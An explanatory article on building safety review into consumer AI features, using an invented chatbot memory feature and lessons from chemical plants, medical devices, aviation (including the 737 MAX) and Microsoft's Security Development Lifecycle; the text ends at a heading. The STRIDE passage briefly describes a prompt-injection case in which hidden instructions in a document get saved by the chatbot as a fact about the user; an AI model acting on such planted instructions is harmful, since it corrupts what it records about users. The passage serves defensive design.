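# Safety by design in consumer AI products: how safety review is built into feature development

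## How an AI feature gets from idea to launch, and where safety review fits

Safety by design means looking for ways a product could hurt people while its makers are still designing it, and changing the design in response. The usual comparison is to the seatbelt, which carmakers fit as standard before anyone crashes. *Safety by Design*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), whose members deal with abuse and harm at online companies, includes this comparison. The guide covers the practice from the first sketch of a product to monitoring after launch. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has also published principles for the practice in its own *Safety by Design* (2019).

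According to TSPA's *SbD*, safety by design aims to prevent or reduce harm where a company can, and to give people some recourse where it cannot. In consumer AI products such as chatbots, voice assistants and image generators, much of this work happens in safety reviews, which are structured checks of a new function or a model update. Each review ends in a list of requirements, an approval or a refusal.

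### Model, product and feature

A model is the trained program that turns an input into text, speech or pictures. A product is what people open, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which has run on many models. The product also includes the company's standing instructions to the model, the accounts, the filters and the age rules. A feature is one function of the product, such as memory, voice or alerts for parents.

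Any one of these can introduce harm while the others stay the same. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this for memory in *HUSH-Bench*. They wrote 2,400 harmless requests and gave each to four models, with and without a record of earlier conversations that contained something sensitive. In their example, a user asks for ideas for a quiet Saturday, and the bad answer steers the user back to an LGBTQ support group from an old conversation. A score from 0 to 100 measured how much answers drew on earlier conversations when the user hadn't asked for that. Without the record, no model scored above 0.3. With it, GPT-5.4-mini scored between 8.9 and 26.6, depending on the type of memory, and the other three models scored between 51.3 and 83.0.

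The same results suggest that changing only the model beneath a memory feature may make the feature behave quite differently. Given the same full record, GPT-5.4-mini scored 11.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83.0. The test covered only ten fictional people and single requests in English, with another AI model as the main judge, but the gaps are large.

Some harms come from the product alone, so a better-behaved model would not prevent them. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* criticizes debates on AI safety for confusing models with the products people use every day, and it mentions one such harm, search engines archiving people's AI chats.

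### The people involved

A product manager decides what a feature is for, sets its schedule and is accountable for whether people use it. Engineers build it. *How do Tech Companies Work* (Stamos, 2026), written for Stanford students, describes the trust-and-safety staff who work with them: some write rules for the whole platform, some advise a single product team, data scientists measure how often things go wrong, and operations staff handle incoming cases. Lawyers advise on both planned and existing products. For some features, the company also needs outside experts, such as psychiatrists. An executive makes the decision when these people disagree.

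The people involved in a launch do not all want the same thing. Stamos notes that many executives see trust and safety as a "cost center" that slows development and reduces engagement. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, made a similar point in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Krieger said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not evaluated mainly on privacy. Meta does evaluate its product teams on how quickly they launch.

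A reviewer who asks for a month's delay is therefore asking a colleague to accept a visible setback for a benefit nobody will see, because the benefit is that a harm never happens. TSPA's *Implementing Safety by Design* acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure this benefit, which makes it important to settle beforehand who makes the final decision. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP), an industry group, includes an accountable team or manager among its examples of good practice.

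### From idea to full release

The following example is invented. A company runs a chatbot for adults and teenagers. Its product manager wants the chatbot to remember what people tell it from one conversation to the next.

At the idea stage, the feature is only a paragraph in a planning document, so a reviewer can still question all of it, including whether teenagers should have it and whether it should save only what people ask it to save. Changing these decisions takes only a conversation. *Safety by Design*, from the international development organisation IREX, has product managers ask in planning meetings how people could misuse the feature, and the team then picks one or two simple improvements to make before launch.

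Next, the team writes a specification that states what the feature saves, for how long, who can see it, and whether it is on or off when a user first opens the app. Changing the design at this stage takes some rewriting and perhaps some discussion, so this is the natural time for a risk assessment. Product, engineering, legal and policy staff pool what they know about how the design could cause harm and agree on a plan to reduce it.

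Engineers then build a prototype. The reviewer can try it, which tends to reveal things that were not apparent from the specification. Default settings, wording and the instructions to the model are still easy to change at this stage, but the underlying structure is not. For example, if the reviewer now wants conversations about a crisis stored separately from everything else, engineers have to rebuild part of the storage, which may take weeks.

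A feature usually has a launch date by the time it reaches testing. The company runs offline evaluations, which give the system prepared prompts without real users and score its answers. These are quick to repeat each time the model changes, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought to write down. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes tests for the memory update that the company began releasing in June 2026. They check whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. They mostly measure usefulness, though the preferences include instructions not to bring up a certain person again.

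Red teaming finds some of the problems that prepared prompts miss. People or other programs try to make the product behave harmfully so that engineers can fix the weaknesses they find. A red team for the invented feature might borrow a family member's unlocked phone and see what the chatbot reveals. eSafety's *Embedding safety in internal policies and procedures* also recommends a trial before launch by employees ("dogfooding") or by a selected group of outside users ("beta testing"). A reviewer can still get filters, thresholds and instructions changed at this stage, but deeper changes delay the launch.

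A limited release gives the feature to some real users. In an A/B test, a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. This detects common effects well, such as whether people come back more often, but it detects rare harms poorly. Suppose the memory feature seriously hurts one user in 100,000. A test that gives it to 50,000 people has about a 61% chance of including no such case, yet at 100 million users the same rate means 1,000 people seriously hurt.

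In a staged release, the company opens the feature gradually to more users while watching for problems. OpenAI released its 2026 memory update first to paying users in the United States and planned to extend it to other countries and free users over the following weeks. Such a schedule may have reasons other than safety. Extending the update to free users became practical after OpenAI cut the computing power it needed about fivefold. The stages protect people only if someone checks for harm between them and has the authority to stop the release. A reviewer at this point can have the feature narrowed or switched off quickly, but some users will already have encountered the fault.

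After full release, switching a feature off takes away something people have come to rely on. A correction must also cover data already saved. If the invented company decides in the third month to stop saving health details, it still holds the earlier ones, and someone must write a program to find and delete them.

Monitoring has no end date because the feature keeps changing. eSafety lists seven points at which to review safety, from the business case to routine maintenance. ChatGPT's memory feature shows why the later reviews are needed. In 2024 it was a list of notes, and OpenAI says it relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. In 2025 a background process began to draw on past chats as well, and in 2026 a much more capable version of that process took over. A review of the 2024 feature would be of little use in assessing the 2026 version, which has the same name.

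### Four hazards of a memory feature

Reviewers usually rate a hazard by its severity and its likelihood. The two often differ. TSPA gives spam as an example of something very common but rarely severe. For the invented chatbot, a first hazard analysis (a systematic list of what could go wrong and what would prevent it) might contain these entries. The ratings are also invented, and they describe each hazard before the company has added any protection.

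| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot brings up a past crisis during an unrelated conversation | High | High |
| It saves a health detail unasked, and someone who shares the account sees it | High | Medium |
| It records a passing state as a lasting trait, so that a bad month becomes "has depression" | Medium | High |
| Remembered troubles make a dangerous request look understandable, and the chatbot helps | Very high | Low |

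Each row is based on research on real systems. The scores from Xu and colleagues support the high likelihood in the first. The second and third draw on *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over 95% of the memory entries followed a message in which the user had not asked ChatGPT to remember anything, and the entries tended to record temporary symptoms as permanent diagnoses. The study identified requests by looking for phrases such as "remember this" in the message just before each entry, so it would miss unusually worded requests, but these are very unlikely to explain such a high figure. *FTA-Mem* (2026), a paper on memory for emotional conversations, adds that wrong or outdated entries can persist and influence later answers. The last row draws on *When Personalization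 Legitimizes Risks* (2026), which warns that memories of a user's emotional state or circumstances can make a harmful request seem more justifiable.

For the past crisis, the design change is to keep such conversations out of general memory. OpenAI made a similar choice when it announced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024. According to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), the company said it had steered the system away from proactively remembering health details. The audit by Zaman and Hoque suggests that this steering did not work very well. Forgetting health details can also mean losing useful advice. One person told Axios that ChatGPT remembered her lab results and recommended a travel vaccination that a nurse had left out, and the nurse agreed with the addition.

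Remembering past conversations can also make an AI product safer. A system with no record of last week's conversation about suicide may treat a question about medicine doses as ordinary. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short factual notes, separate from general memory, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only where there is a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create the notes and how long to consider them. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These gains don't measure how often the model still answered badly, but keeping safety notes separate from general memory seems sound, and the invented company could do the same.

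Removing a sensitive disclosure from memory would have to include removing other entries that allude to it. The memory systems that Xu and colleagues tested passed the sensitive disclosure itself to the model in only 23% to 30% of cases, yet three of the four models still raised private history at high rates, probably because related entries and summaries remained.

The safeguard is an instruction telling the model not to use sensitive history unless the current message gives a reason to. In the same experiments, a one-sentence version brought every model's score down to 0.3 or less. Although the instruction is easy to add and effective, rebuilding the storage may still be worth the effort. One reason is that the instruction has to work again with every new model, in long conversations and in other languages, none of which the experiments covered. It also doesn't protect a user whose partner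 opens the list of memories. A second safeguard that would help there is letting users see what information shaped an answer and edit or delete it, which ChatGPT does, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.

The warning is a notice, shown when memory is on, that the chatbot may remember what people tell it and use it in later conversations. It also shows them where to delete this information. *FTA-Mem* calls for such a notice to be clear in emotional-support products. This is the weakest of the measures, as safety engineers in older industries would expect, because someone in distress is unlikely to read it.

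The reviewer may then be able to make the hazard launch-blocking, depending on how the company organises its reviews. A launch-blocking hazard delays the release until it is resolved.

### Advice, approval and repair

Companies use "safety review" to describe arrangements that have little in common. In one, a safety specialist works inside the product team and attends its meetings from the idea stage onwards. The specialist knows the feature well and raises concerns while changes are still easy to make. But the product manager can overrule the specialist's advice, and a specialist who has spent six months with the team may want the launch as much as everyone else.

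At an independent launch gate, named people outside the team decide whether the feature may proceed. However, they often get involved late and depend on what the team chooses to show them. Meta long had such a gate, where risk assessors had to approve product updates before they went out to its billions of users. In 2025 Allyn and Bond reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually get an instant decision with a list of requirements, and verify for itself that it had met them. People would review new kinds of risk, or projects for which the team wanted more feedback.

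Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, although the documents showed that it was also considering automation for youth risk and AI safety. Sherman, a Meta executive, gave a milder account in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff. In his example, software applies data-deletion rules that people wrote in advance, and a person still does the final review. Meta's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) reports tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that volume is a real argument for some automation.

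Using software to apply a written rule weakens a review gate only slightly. Letting the product team decide whether anyone outside it looks at the feature weakens the gate more, because the approval then becomes a self-assessment. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments at Meta had turned into "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. A questionnaire would easily establish that the hypothetical memory feature stores health information, but it would be less likely to prompt the team to ask what happens when the chatbot mentions a dead parent on the anniversary of the funeral.

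The online industry has traditionally fixed safety problems after launch. TSPA describes content moderation, in which staff or software review material after someone has created it, as the dominant approach so far. For a chatbot, repair means reading complaints, investigating incidents and changing the feature. Every company needs to do this because even a test on 50,000 people can miss a lot, but TSPA describes a mature company as also having safety staff on every major product and a formal review before launch. A company that relies on repair alone can't act until it learns that something has gone wrong, and a user whom the chatbot has reminded of the worst week of their life may close the app without telling anyone.

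## How factories, medicine and aviation learned to design for safety, 1960s to 2010s

Chemical companies, builders, drug makers and airlines also once learned about many dangers only after someone had died. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, engineers and regulators in these industries developed ways to find more dangers during design. AI companies' safety practices are now usually compared with these methods. Each method depends on certain conditions, such as a design that doesn't change after review, and a chatbot meets only some of them.

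### Chemical plants

On 1 June 1974 a chemical works at Flixborough in England exploded and killed 28 people. The works passed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid used in making nylon, through a row of six heated reactors. About two months before the explosion, the staff had found a crack in one reactor, removed that reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. They drew the pipe full-size in chalk on the workshop floor, but nobody calculated whether it would withstand the forces its bends created. The pipe broke and released a cloud of cyclohexane, which ignited.

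In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd treat the poor engineering of this bypass as the main cause. They add that the release would have done much less harm if the plant had held less cyclohexane, kept it below its boiling point, or put its control room farther away.

Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British company ICI, set out a general principle of safe design in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering Progress (2012), he suggested that engineers should remove hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures. Engineers call this inherently safer design. A plant that doesn't hold a dangerous chemical doesn't have to rely on alarms, which can break, or operators, who get tired, to protect it from that chemical. Holding less of a chemical also allows for smaller equipment, which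 often costs less.

Even so, the idea spread slowly. In *Inherently safer design*, Kletz (1996) described real progress, but said the idea had caught on much more slowly than quantitative risk assessment, in which engineers calculate how often a plant is likely to fail and with what results. This is probably because engineers can calculate the risk of a finished design, but to cut the stock of cyclohexane they have to change the process before anyone has drawn the plant.

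ICI also developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the consultancy Primatech describes as the most commonly used method for analyzing hazards in industrial processes. Lawley published the method in 1974. An industry guide followed in 1977 and an international standard in 2001, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP*. The current version of the standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), covers defining and preparing a study, holding the examination sessions, and documenting and following up on the results.

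The company first decides which part of the plant to study and appoints a team that includes people who design, run and maintain the plant. The team collects up-to-date drawings and divides the part under study into "nodes", such as a single pipe or vessel. For each node, it writes down what the designers intended, for example that a pipe brings ten cubic metres of cold water an hour to a reactor. It then combines each quantity in this description with guide words from a short list, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", and looks for the causes and consequences of each resulting deviation.

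"No flow" in the water pipe could come from a failed pump or a closed valve. Without cooling, the reactor overheats and may burst. The team notes the existing safeguard, a temperature alarm, and asks whether an operator could react in time. If not, it may recommend an automatic shutdown and name the person who must install it. "More flow" can also be dangerous, because too much cold water can slow the reaction until unused chemicals build up and then react all at once. Most people would not think to ask about too much cooling, but the team has to because "more" is one of the guide words.

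A HAZOP needs a design that can be drawn and a stated intention for each part. It also goes out of date once somebody alters the plant, as the staff at Flixborough did. US regulators addressed this with a requirement called management of change. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, included it in the process safety standard it adopted in 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency's *Management of change* sets out a parallel rule. Before altering chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the plant's operator must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time needed for the change, and who has to authorize it.

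The exception is a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as one that satisfies the design specification, such as a new pump of the same type. The bypass at Flixborough, a bent pipe in place of a reactor, would not have qualified, so this rule would have required somebody to examine it before the plant restarted. Replacing the model under an existing chatbot feature would not qualify either, since the memory tests by Xu and colleagues suggest that the feature may behave quite differently.

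### Workplaces

Kletz's preference for removing hazards also underlies the hierarchy of controls, a general ranking of workplace safety measures. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety, puts elimination first, followed by substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment.

A worker who services an air conditioner on a flat roof could fall. The architect can eliminate that danger by putting the machine on the ground. A parapet around the roof is an engineering control, a ban on going up in high wind is an administrative one, and a harness is protective equipment. Unlike the harness, which works only if the worker puts it on and clips it to something solid every time, the parapet protects everyone, including the careless and the newly hired.

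An older text, also called NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, adds that elimination and substitution tend to be difficult once a process exists.

Two studies of construction deaths tried to estimate how much designers could have done to prevent them. Occupational Health & Safety's *Enhancing Safety Before Breaking Ground* (2008) describes both. The European Foundation for the Improvement of Living and Working Conditions reviewed construction fatalities and attributed about 60% to decisions made before work on the site began, including poor organisation of the work as well as poor design. Behm took a narrower approach in *Establishing the Link between Construction Fatalities and Disabling Injuries* (2004) and in an article the following year. He reviewed 224 US fatality reports, asked in each case whether a different permanent design could have removed or reduced the hazard, and linked 42% of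 the deaths to design.

Both figures rest on judgements made with hindsight, and neither study compared projects whose designers had considered safety with those whose designers had not. The figures therefore measure missed opportunities, only some of which a real design review would catch. But they do correct a bias in earlier research. Behm points out that Abdelhamid and Everett, who had traced the root causes of US construction accidents, looked at activities and conditions on the site and left out the design phase. Looking only at the site naturally leads an investigator to blame the builder or the worker.

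### Medical devices

Medical device regulators turned the same preference into a documented procedure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced "design controls" in 1996. It had found that about 44% of the quality problems behind device recalls over a six-year period came from design errors, which careful manufacturing could not have corrected.

Under design controls, a manufacturer turns users' needs into testable requirements, reviews the design at planned points, and records each change. It must also verify that the design meets the written requirements and validate that the device works for the people who will use it. Validation is meant to find faults that verification can miss. For example, an infusion pump could deliver exactly the dose on its screen, and so pass verification, yet kill a patient because a tired nurse misread the decimal point.

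ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing risk in medical devices. The manufacturer lists hazards, estimates how severe and how probable each harm is, and compares the result with limits it set beforehand. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must first consider a safer design, then protective measures, then information for users. To prevent an overdose from a drug pump, for example, it would first consider a reservoir too small to hold a fatal dose, then a cut-off that stops the pump at a set limit, and only then a warning in the manual. Afterwards it checks whether the remedy has created a new hazard, such as a small reservoir that runs dry overnight. It also has to keep collecting information once the device is on sale.

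When nobody can estimate a probability, as often happens with software, the standard calls for the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and judge the risk from their severity. This approach would suit a chatbot well.

The US rules changed on 2 February 2026. FDA now incorporates the international standard ISO 13485:2016 into its regulation and follows a new inspection process, according to its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). Design controls are now called "design and development". Jones Day's *FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule* (2024), a law firm's commentary, concludes that the new rule doesn't fundamentally change what an effective quality system requires.

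The old rule required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 calls for specialists but does not state this requirement. The FDA apparently intends to keep the practice. An attendee's notes on an agency session in January, *FDA Town Hall* (2026), record that speakers expect design review teams to be independent in their decisions.

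### Medicines

Nobody can predict everything a drug will do in the human body from its molecular structure, so drug safety depends mostly on trials. The sedative thalidomide, sold in many countries from the late 1950s, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. In 1962 the US Congress responded by requiring drug makers to prove with controlled studies that a new drug works, and by giving the FDA more control over testing.

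In phase 1, researchers typically give the drug to between 20 and 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and which doses cause side effects. In phase 2, they test it on up to a few hundred patients with the disease. In phase 3, they give it to several hundred or several thousand patients, usually alongside a group who receive a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA can stop the trials at any phase. Large trials often also have an independent committee that reviews the results during the trial and can recommend ending it.

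A trial that gives a drug to 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000, just as an A/B test can miss a rare harm. Regulators therefore continue to monitor drugs after approval. Britain's Yellow Card scheme has collected doctors' reports of suspected side effects since 1964.

Such reports reveal unusual injuries, like those from thalidomide, much better than common ones. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a trial with a placebo group showed that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Complaints alone also can't show whether a chatbot makes depression worse, because many users were depressed before they first opened it.

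Drug trials need a product that stays the same, since results for one molecule are weak evidence about another. They also need time, a comparison group and an authority that is able and willing to keep the product off the market for years.

### Aircraft certification

Aviation regulators set numerical limits on failure. Before an airliner can carry passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its equivalent abroad must certify the design. The manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and classifies each failure by its worst effect, which determines how rare the failure must be. The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines the frequencies in words, and the agency's guidance gives figures for them.

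| Class of failure | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew | Several times across a number of aircraft | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries, or a crew close to losing control | A few times in the life of the whole fleet | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | Not expected in the life of the whole fleet | 1 in 1 billion |

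The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure comes from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the one-in-ten-million rate among them.

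No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, so engineers combine the known failure rates of parts. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, provided the failures are independent and the rates are right. Engineers don't calculate a failure rate this way for software, which doesn't wear out. Instead, the class of failure a program could cause determines how strictly they must write and test it.

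Calculations can be wrong, so there is a second safeguard. Under the FAA's current rule, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added this wording to the regulation. Before then, the principle was in the agency's guidance.

The FAA also delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, who are supposed to act on the agency's behalf. The Changed Product Rule allows a new version of an old aircraft to meet some older regulations, and it exempts parts that the changes don't affect from a new assessment. Both arrangements save a great deal of work, and both were in use when Boeing updated the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967.

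### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. One crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two aircraft. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from one sensor.

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and these tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. The software, called MCAS, corrected this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how MCAS changed. In the first design, it worked only at high speeds, in conditions that passenger flights rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6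 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that worked at those speeds and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees.

MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. If the reading was wrong and the pilots corrected the resulting movement, the software moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. Boeing had earlier built a gentler MCAS for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the stick.

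Boeing did reassess MCAS after making it more powerful, contrary to a common summary. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, notes that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator. Boeing kept its original rating of "major", two classes below the worst. The test was flawed because it moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the broken sensor behind the movement. On a real flight, that sensor would also shake the pilot's control column and set off speed and altitude warnings. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognize the problem and act immediately.

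This assumption mattered because the "major" rating did not require a second sensor. A 2012 simulator test should have cast doubt on it. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents but didn't report it to the FAA, and no specific FAA rule required it to. In December 2015 an engineer who also reviewed designs on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Six months later another engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought they weren't, except that a pilot might fight the system and end up with the plane badly out of balance.

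The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the safety assessments were not consistently updated as MCAS evolved. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), the US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing had sent the FAA no documents detailing the increase in MCAS's power. FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly informed regulators about the expanded MCAS and that FAA staff had seen it in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because the FAA staff who learned of the change weren't the ones who had to judge its safety. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification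 plans to Boeing.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep attention away from MCAS. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact", and the employees agreed to describe it externally as an addition to an existing system. On the morning that managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

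On the Indonesian flight, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other, and the automatic system pushed the nose down more than 20 times. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the stabilizer's electric control. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the same switches, but the nose was already too low to hold up easily. The electric control seems to have come back on shortly before the crash. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told reporters that neither crew had reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would.

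Investigators disagreed somewhat about where the main fault lay. The House committee's staff blamed Boeing for its assumptions and lack of openness, and the FAA for weak oversight. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process was inadequate. It also found that the delegation structure did not make Boeing's reviewers independent enough. The international team judged that the Changed Product Rule worked for separate changes but handled their combined effects poorly. The team recommended that manufacturers have safety staff who are independent of the designers and have the authority to influence the design.

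According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, the inspector general found that the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant. Boeing did not list MCAS, so the agency did not focus on it. Of the inspector general's findings, this one seems most relevant to AI companies. Meta's planned questionnaires for product teams have the same weakness.

When the FAA approved the redesigned MAX in November 2020, it made the compliance decisions itself instead of delegating them, according to HSToday. The wider reforms have taken longer. The inspector general's page on the 2021 audit still lists two of the 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

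### How far the methods prevent accidents

The 737 MAX was an exception in an industry with a very good safety record. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and said certification had played a major role. Pilot training, air traffic control, maintenance and accident investigation have also contributed, so it is hard to say how many lives design review alone has saved.

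Drug trials provide more direct evidence. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Many of these don't work, but some are harmful, and the trials stop them when only a few hundred or a few thousand people have taken them. The figures for construction deaths and device recalls are weaker evidence, because they count harms that better design might have prevented rather than harms that a review did prevent. There is good evidence that these reviews find dangerous faults, but much less on how far accidents fall when an industry introduces them.

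### What a chatbot lacks

A chatbot differs from a pump or a pill mainly in that it keeps changing after launch, as ChatGPT's memory feature did. It can also answer the same question differently when nobody has changed anything. A single approval before launch is therefore worth less than it is for a drug. Management of change fits better because it assumes the product will keep changing, but a company that updates its chatbot every week needs tests it can repeat every week.

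Numerical safety targets transfer badly to chatbots. A chatbot's harmful answers don't come from parts with known failure rates, and the same answer may be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. Chatbot makers also lack the decades of consistent accident records needed to derive a limit like one in a billion. They can still use the parts of these methods that don't need probabilities. In a HAZOP of the invented company's memory feature, for instance, "more" would mean saving details the user never asked it to save, and "reverse" might mean bringing back something the user had deleted. Writing down the intended behaviour is harder, because people use chatbots for almost anything.

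Nothing about the technology stops a chatbot company from appointing independent reviewers, but usually no outside authority requires it to. In the United States and the European Union, no agency has to approve a general-purpose chatbot before launch the way the FAA approves an airliner. A company can give its reviewers the power to refuse a launch, but it can usually withdraw that power later.

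## Safety review reaches software and the first AI products, 2002 to 2022

Software companies began reviewing designs for danger mainly because customers were losing patience and executives ordered it. Microsoft's security review, which grew out of a 2002 memo, is one of the best-documented early cases.

### Microsoft's turn to security

In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) hit Microsoft's web server software, and some customers reconsidered using it. Microsoft staff recalled in 2022 that after the attacks, the engineers building .NET, the company's new programming platform, paused development to take security training and look for faults.

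On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates extended this approach to the whole company in a memo, which The Register reprinted in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). When employees had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, he wrote, "we need to choose security". If a feature could compromise someone's privacy, they were to solve that problem first. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a slide citing the New York Times, 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for training.

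Some observers were sceptical. The Register noted that Gates's example of good work, a change to the Outlook email program to block viruses, had come only after years of public humiliation. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned that progress towards trustworthy software is harder to judge than progress on speed or features.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

In July 2004 Microsoft turned these emergency efforts into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Lipner and Howard (2005) write in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the SDL was becoming mandatory for any software that handled personal information, that organisations would use, or that connected to a network, while stand-alone games for very young children were exempt. Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, reported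 Howard's estimate that the SDL covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped.

At the requirements stage, the product team asked a central security team for an adviser, called a "security buddy". The adviser stayed with the product until release and told the product team's managers if the security work was falling behind.

At the design stage, the team listed the program's attack surface, meaning every part an outsider could reach, and switched off by default whatever most users didn't need. Howard adds in *How Do They Do It?* that every specification, however short, should have a section on security. The team also had to produce a threat model. For each component, the team listed what was worth protecting and how someone could get at it, estimated how likely each attack was, and chose countermeasures.

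Microsoft's engineers often worked through six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. These categories work much like the guide words in a HAZOP, except that a HAZOP team mostly looks for accidents and a threat-modelling team assumes an intelligent opponent. Under "information disclosure", the team reviewing the invented chatbot's memory feature would consider a jealous partner opening the list of memories. Under "tampering", it might consider hidden instructions in a document, which the chatbot could read and save as a fact about the user. The team could require a password to view the list and prevent the chatbot from saving anything from a document.

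Microsoft's security staff considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the SDL. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing* explains that many vulnerabilities are design faults, which people who check only the code will miss. But Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* acknowledges that there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model.

During implementation, engineers avoided a list of banned functions, ran tools that scan code for common mistakes, and reviewed code by hand. They also used fuzzing, feeding a program corrupted input to see whether it fails. Once the software was complete and outside users were trying it, the team held a "security push", in which everyone went back over the most exposed code, including code from previous versions.

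The central security team ran the Final Security Review two to six months before the software was finished. The review began with a questionnaire and an interview. Reviewers then re-examined bugs that the product team had dismissed as harmless, and checked whether the software could withstand attacks recently reported against similar products. For a major release, they also had people try to break in. The questionnaire guided outside reviewers, whereas the one Meta planned in 2025 was meant to mostly replace them.

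Lipner and Howard stress that this review gave top management a picture of how well the software would withstand attack, not simply a pass or fail grade. Management could then release the software or send parts of it back. The reviewers therefore had power only if managers were willing to act on bad news. At first they were, and the review significantly changed the default settings of Windows Server 2003.

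Lipner and Howard also warn against relying on the break-in test. They argue that if testers find many faults, the earlier stages have failed, and the team should repeat that work instead of fixing only what the testers happened to find. The same reasoning applies to red teaming a chatbot two weeks before launch.

After release, staff investigated each reported vulnerability and asked which test or tool could have caught it. Microsoft used the answers to update the SDL twice a year.

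### How much the SDL helped

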